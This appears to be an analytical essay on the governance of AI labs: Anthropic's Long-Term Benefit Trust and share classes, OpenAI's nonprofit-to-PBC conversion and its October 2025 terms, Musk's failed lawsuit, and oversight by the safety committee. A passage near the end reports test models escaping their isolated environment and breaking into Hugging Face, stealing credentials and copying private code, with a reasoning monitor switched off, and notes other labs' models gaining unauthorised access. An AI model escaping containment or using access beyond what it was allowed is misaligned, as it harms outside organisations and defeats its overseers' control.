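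### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, and they designed their structure in advance instead of adapting a charity. Anthropic is a PBC whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In 2023 it created Class T shares and gave them to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company. Their shares let them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, at first one of five and eventually a majority.

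In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman argue for this design, which they helped draft as Anthropic's outside lawyers. The founders believed that law had not caught up with AI, and that a lab could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. They therefore wanted a structure that could commit the company to safety and still let it earn profits for investors. Anthropic had extreme events in mind and did not expect the trust to interfere with ordinary commercial decisions. The company's example was making sure that managers evaluate future models for catastrophic risks before racing to market.

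The trustees can ask for any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though the company may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information. This gives them better access than OpenAI's old board had in practice, when it depended heavily on Altman's word, but it helps only if the trustees know what to ask for.

Enforcement is a weaker point. The trust has no beneficiaries who could sue, so its agreement gives that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that stockholders might sue a trustee who hurt the company but would be unlikely to sue one who let it do something dangerous and profitable.

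Morley and colleagues describe three ways to amend the arrangement:

- The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could do so, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders can make a change without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic calls the supermajority provision a "failsafe", and Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". The required supermajority rises over time, but Anthropic did not publish the figure when it announced the trust. The company defended the provision by saying that the trust was an experiment and that few people get something like this right on the first try. It also said it was not yet ready to recommend the trust as an example for others to follow.

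The trust was slow to use its power. It was due to gain the right to elect a majority of the board after Anthropic had raised $6 billion, and the *Harvard Law Review* chapter calculated that this would happen by 2025 at the latest. Yet its appointees became a majority only on 14 April 2026, when the trust chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, according to a company announcement quoted by Kingston, a business ethics professor. When Anthropic loosened its policy on pausing two months earlier, the trust's appointees did not yet have a majority, although the trust had apparently already gained the right to appoint one.

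That majority is less independent than it sounds because it includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder. Fried and Reiter list the other three trust-appointed directors as Narasimhan and the technology executives Reed Hastings and Jay Kreps. Without Amodei, the trust's appointees hold only three of the seven seats. Even with her, they make up 57 percent of the board, and before the listing some decisions could require the votes of at least 61 percent of the directors, or the consent of one whom investors had elected.

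The trust's membership has changed too. Its first five trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the AI safety nonprofit Alignment Research Center. By January 2026 there were three trustees, with backgrounds mainly in global health, law and national security. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Such trustees may be well placed to judge whether managers are honest, the central question at OpenAI in 2023, but they would need outside help to judge whether a model is safe.

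### Doing too little and doing too much

*Amoral Drift* takes its title from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used the phrase for the way market pressure makes public companies give up their social commitments. The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people when they limited the power of shareholders. Both also gave shares to staff and to the technology companies that supply their computing power, groups the chapter calls "superstakeholders". These groups want profit as much as any shareholder does, and they can cripple the company by leaving.

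Shares also change what employees want. Someone on a salary benefits from a stable employer, whereas someone with a large stake may prefer a risky strategy that could make them rich. A share sale in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year before, so its staff had a lot to lose in a dispute with the board. That financial stake explains the 2023 staff letter reasonably well, but it can't explain everything staff do, since some OpenAI employees had earlier threatened to quit over a plan they thought was dangerous.

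The chapter considers paying staff in shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals. But safety is hard to measure, and such awards usually pay out after about three years, while some dangers may take decades to appear. A lab could instead pay staff in cash raised by selling bonds that are cancelled if it keeps to its mission, but few investors would buy such bonds. The chapter concludes that a public worried about AI should not leave the problem to private arrangements, a conclusion close to Rozenshtein's view in 2023.

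Fried and Reiter raise the opposite danger, that protected directors will do too much. In their example, Unilever bought the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to a board of self-selecting directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement worked quietly for two decades. In July 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever then faced boycotts and lawsuits, several American states sold its securities, and it lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the partner everything it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently, which the directors had tried to stop.

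"Ben & Jerry's risk" is the risk that directors will hurt investors and also damage their own mission. Fried and Reiter count the 2023 firing at OpenAI as a second case, because it endangered investors and left the company with fewer people focused on safety. They predict that few companies will again combine profit-seeking investors with self-appointed guardians of a conflicting mission. Their sample is tiny, since by their count only three companies have ever done so. Fried was also an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

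OpenAI fits the other theory just as well, because staff and Microsoft had more power than the directors. One can say that the board did too much or that it was too weak, but the two views call for conflicting remedies. A kill switch would have protected OpenAI's investors in 2023 by making it easier to remove the board, but it would not have helped the board act on its doubts about Altman.

Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the kill switch makes Anthropic's arrangement workable because its guardians "can't go too far", though he accepted that nobody had tested it. He and Reiter do not expect investors to use it when humanity is at risk. That is reassuring only if investors can recognise such a risk. A dispute is more likely to arise when the directors want a delay because they see a serious danger, the investors disagree,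 and neither side can prove its case.

### The founders' vote after the share offering

Anthropic's listing changed who could realistically use the kill switch. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of common stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that the public could buy only Class A.

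| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
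| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The trust kept its majority of the board, and no sale of shares can dilute it. But the founders now have more votes on general matters than all the other stockholders combined. Fried and Reiter had expected a listing to weaken the founders, who each appeared to own slightly less than 2 percent, and so make it easier for investors to remove the trust. Instead, the Class F share strengthened the founders and made it harder for investors to remove the trust. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, but Wall Street investors alone probably cannot.

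This protects the trust from investors better than the old arrangement did. Class N also limits the votes of the suppliers that the *Harvard Law Review* chapter identified as a concern, but their informal control remains. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion on hand before the listing. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to lend it money to help pay for that equipment. Zinner reports that Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock. A company with obligations that large can't easily afford a long pause, no matter who elects its directors.

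The trust is much weaker against the founders. If its directors fired Dario Amodei, the chief executive, he and the other founders could ask the staff to help them overrule it. Anthropic's employees could reverse the decision with a vote, whereas OpenAI's had to threaten to leave. The founders may well use their power to defend safety against investors, since they started the company because they were worried about OpenAI's direction. For now, though, the arrangement relies more on their judgement than on the trustees'. Mowshowitz expects control to pass to the trustees once enough of the founders have left.

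## The dispute over OpenAI's conversion, 2025 to 2026

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had to change an existing charity. In December 2024 it announced that a public benefit corporation (PBC) would take over the business. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and spend its money on health care, education and science. Altman explained the change by saying that in 2015 the founders had not really known how anyone would build or use AGI. OpenAI's lawyers later argued that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026).

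On 5 May 2025 OpenAI revised the plan so that it would still create the PBC, but under the nonprofit's control. The company said it had listened to civic leaders and to the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the officials more of the credit, attributing the change to their "engagement and prompting".

The Not for Private Gain letter had asked the attorneys general in April to ensure that the nonprofit kept control, so OpenAI seemed to have granted its main request. But Hedley told Frazier that the revision had "little impact" on his concerns. On 12 May he and a smaller group of co-authors wrote to the attorneys general again, objecting that the new plan dropped the limit on investors' profits and might not require the company to put its mission first. OpenAI was also defending itself against a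 separate petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, which it accused of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

### Whether money can replace control

Hedley and Weiss debated the revised plan on Lawfare Daily on 22 May. Most press coverage had asked what the nonprofit's stake was worth and whether it would get a fair price, which Hedley thought was the wrong question. A charity that exists to protect a patch of rainforest, he said, does not advance its mission by selling the trees to a lumber company, however good the price.

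Rozenshtein, one of the hosts, asked why the nonprofit shouldn't take the money. Hedley's side believed that OpenAI might build AGI, so a fair price would be enormous, perhaps a trillion dollars. The nonprofit could then stop running a chatbot company and spend the money on making AGI go well, whoever built it.

Hedley replied that donors who wanted this could have invested in Google and other AI companies in 2015 and given the returns to a foundation. OpenAI offered them a board with a legal duty to the public. If investors wanted to release a model next week, the board could insist on two more months of testing. He also asked why investors would want the change if it made the nonprofit richer, since its gain would presumably come from them.

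The point about testing is the strongest, because even a foundation with a trillion dollars couldn't order a lab to wait. The point about investors is weaker. Weiss denied that the two sides were in a zero-sum game, because a structure that attracted money and staff on better terms could make OpenAI more valuable and leave both better off. He added that attention to safety is often good business, and that investors can have legitimate reasons to want a different structure.

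Hedley answered that the 2019 structure already let OpenAI raise money and sell products when doing so also served the public. In his view, the new structure would let the company help investors at the public's expense, which was all the old one prohibited. He is right about the legal duties, but a smaller share of a better-funded company can be worth more than a larger share of a struggling one.

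They also disagreed about whether a stronger OpenAI would serve the mission. Weiss treated building AGI as the first part of that mission. Hedley said that OpenAI could fulfil the mission even if someone else built AGI, and that racing to build it could add to the danger.

### Legal defaults and informal control

Hedley's fears about the PBC mostly concerned its default rules. He objected to the vague duty to balance interests, and to the nonprofit having much less power as a shareholder than it had as the company's manager. He had heard that the nonprofit might be able to appoint directors but not fire them. The attorneys general would also lose any power the nonprofit lost. Hedley suspected that OpenAI had presented an old idea as a concession. The Financial Times had reported in February that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover.

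Weiss thought the defaults "don't matter much". Startups write many of their own rules by contract, and recent changes to Delaware law had made it easier for shareholders to take over decisions that normally belong to the board. OpenAI could therefore end up with a PBC very different from the one the statute describes.

Weiss also argued that Frazier and colleagues' listeners should look beyond formal rights. OpenAI depends on its investors and on Altman much as a young startup depends on its backers and founder, so they will have power over it no matter who holds the board seats. The old board ran into this informal control in 2023. Weiss offered two readings of the 2019 structure. Its designers may have wanted the nonprofit to have complete control and failed, or they may have expected investors and the founder to be powerful anyway and given the nonprofit all the formal control as a balance.

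Weiss concluded that critics should compare the new structure with how OpenAI worked in practice, and that by this comparison the conversion would change less than it seemed to. But on his second reading, informal control is a reason to keep the nonprofit's formal powers. If Altman and the investors already have informal power, giving them more formal power removes the balance.

Rozenshtein ended by asking why this mattered when OpenAI had so many rivals. He thought Google was probably in the best position, and that OpenAI might well not reach AGI first. (Rozenshtein has since joined Anthropic's technical staff, on leave from his university.) Hedley said that OpenAI was still among the few leaders and should keep promises it had made in public for a decade. Above all, Hedley argued, it was supposed to be a role model. When one lab publishes its plans for testing models, others face criticism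 if they don't do the same. Weiss agreed that OpenAI mattered even if it came second, noting that Xerox had the first graphical interface but Apple and Microsoft did more to bring it to the public.

The role-model argument also applies to a lab that loosens its commitments, because doing so makes it easier for other labs to loosen theirs. Anthropic's 2026 policy on pausing explicitly depends on what its competitors release.

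### The October 2025 terms

The attorneys general let the conversion go ahead in October 2025, after OpenAI made 20 concessions, by Not for Private Gain's count. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit holds Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. On safety and security matters, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend the PBC's board meetings but can't be one of its directors.

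The table compares these terms with the 2019 structure and with what Hedley expected if OpenAI followed the legal defaults.

| | 2019 structure | Hedley's reading, May 2025 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission priority | Over every decision | None, only a vague duty to balance | Over safety and security decisions |
| Profit cap | Profits above the cap go to the nonprofit | Gone | Gone; the nonprofit gets a 26 percent stake and a right to more shares |
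| Rights over AGI | The nonprofit's, and outside Microsoft's licence | Gone | Gone, apart from the nonprofit's safety powers and its choice of directors |
| Power to remove directors | The nonprofit runs the company itself | Probably none for the nonprofit | The nonprofit can remove them, and so can two-thirds of shareholders, within limits |
| Public enforcement | Attorneys general, through the nonprofit's full control | Almost none | Attorneys general, through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the 2025 agreements |

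Hedley's fears about the profit cap and AGI came true. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first.

The nonprofit can fire directors, contrary to his fear. Other shareholders can too, with a two-thirds majority, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. They could gradually remove directors who seemed too devoted to the mission, though the nonprofit's own shares make the two-thirds majority harder to reach.

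The mission kept its priority in safety decisions, where Hedley most wanted it, but lost it elsewhere. Lobbying, for example, can greatly affect the public without obviously being a safety decision. The PBC also adopted OpenAI's Charter, including the promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is closer to AGI. Not for Private Gain points out that the promise is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

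Weiss was right that OpenAI could depart from the defaults. Hedley had also said that it could write the mission's priority into the certificate, but he assumed it wouldn't unless someone made it commit. The attorneys general made it commit, so the terms support the case for public pressure more than the case for leaving the matter to private bargaining.

The nonprofit's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, compared with the $30 billion reported in January. Microsoft got 27 percent, according to Tech Policy Press. The nonprofit will also receive extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would raise the company's value from about $500 billion at the time to roughly $5 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed the number of extra shares or the original profit caps, so it is impossible to tell whether the shares make up for the nonprofit's lost claim to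 profits above the caps. Not for Private Gain raises the concern that the extra shares give the nonprofit a reason to favour speed over caution.

Rozenshtein's idea of taking the money has therefore been partly tested. By the end of 2025 the nonprofit's holdings were worth about $167 billion, but it gave away only about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That year is a poor test because the conversion closed in late October. In March 2026 the nonprofit planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, which is less than 1 percent of its wealth, while a private foundation would have to spend 5 percent.

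### Two state officials or a federal charter

Frazier's article of 15 May 2025 argues that two state attorneys general should not decide the structure of a company like OpenAI. He doubts they have the resources, and he argues that relying on states produces a patchwork of laws that are unevenly enforced. Large labs can then risk acting on strained readings of the law, perhaps at the expense of smaller competitors. He proposes a federal charter, a national form of incorporation for frontier labs. Congress or another single authority would approve each lab's structure, and Congress could fund enforcement at whatever level it chose.

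The two officials did better than this argument suggests. Delaware spent over a year on its review and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. California investigated for a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). They coordinated their work and obtained largely matching terms, so no patchwork resulted. California can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review certain later changes to the structure.

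But California's interests differed somewhat from humanity's. The first term in its memorandum keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state, and the preamble emphasizes jobs and tax revenue. A company that can threaten to leave the state has more leverage over a state official than over a national one.

A federal charter could also cover labs that were never charities. The attorneys general could demand these terms only because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and they have no similar authority over Google or Meta. This is probably the best argument for Frazier's proposal, though he emphasizes uniformity and resources more.

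But the federal government has its own interests. McDonnell and Rozenshtein had warned that governments might want AI for an arms race. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI has since proposed that AI companies give the federal government a 5 percent stake. A government that owned shares in labs would profit from the companies it was supposed to restrain. Frazier also describes the charter as an alternative to state incorporation. If labs could choose between the two, they would presumably choose whichever had looser requirements. He does not say which structures the federal authority should approve, which is what Hedley and Weiss were arguing about.

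### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI's charity $38 million, sued in August 2024 to enforce its original purpose, alleging breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. OpenAI replied that his donations came with no conditions and that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit. According to Fortune, the court had to decide whether Musk's exchanges with Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust and, if so, whether the two men broke it by restructuring OpenAI so that the nonprofit's board lost sole control of the business.

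The jury never reached those questions because it found that Musk had sued too late. It took less than two hours to decide this on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, and stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk had three years to sue, and the jurors found that he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, according to Swift and Miller's *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

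Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The Conversation's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicts that an appeal would also depend on timing, and presents the case as a warning against relying on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. That warning seems right, since even a very rich donor with good lawyers could not get a ruling on whether OpenAI had kept to its purpose.

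### The first year of the new structure

The trial produced some evidence about how the nonprofit uses its powers. Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had delayed others by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. This is encouraging, but OpenAI has not explained when or why the delays happened, so they may have been only a minor inconvenience to the company.

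Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave less reassuring testimony, describing the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Under the 2025 agreements, the nonprofit is supposed to oversee the PBC's safety decisions, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had any staff to do this.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole its credentials and copied private code. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed testing. One of OpenAI's main safeguards, a system that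 monitors models' written reasoning, was not running on these tests.

The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, was useless here because OpenAI had not released the models. Its responsibilities also include how OpenAI develops models, so it could have stepped in earlier if it had known about the problem. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told it. California's attorney general is investigating, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year.

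The break-in is also a better answer to Rozenshtein's last question than either guest gave in 2025, because it shows that a lab doesn't have to reach AGI first to do harm. But models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems too, and no reform of OpenAI's board could have prevented that.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment gave the committee more technical expertise. The 2025 agreements also required a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and his appointment met that condition about six weeks before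 the deadline. The other nine of the 11 directors still sit on both boards, so the nonprofit's directors are mostly supervising themselves.

OpenAI had not amended the PBC's charter by September 2026, but it was reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. The nonprofit must approve most new shares that carry votes on directors. It must also give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to any significant cut in its Class N rights. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court but no power to veto the change. The nonprofit's board would decide first, and most of its members also help run the PBC.
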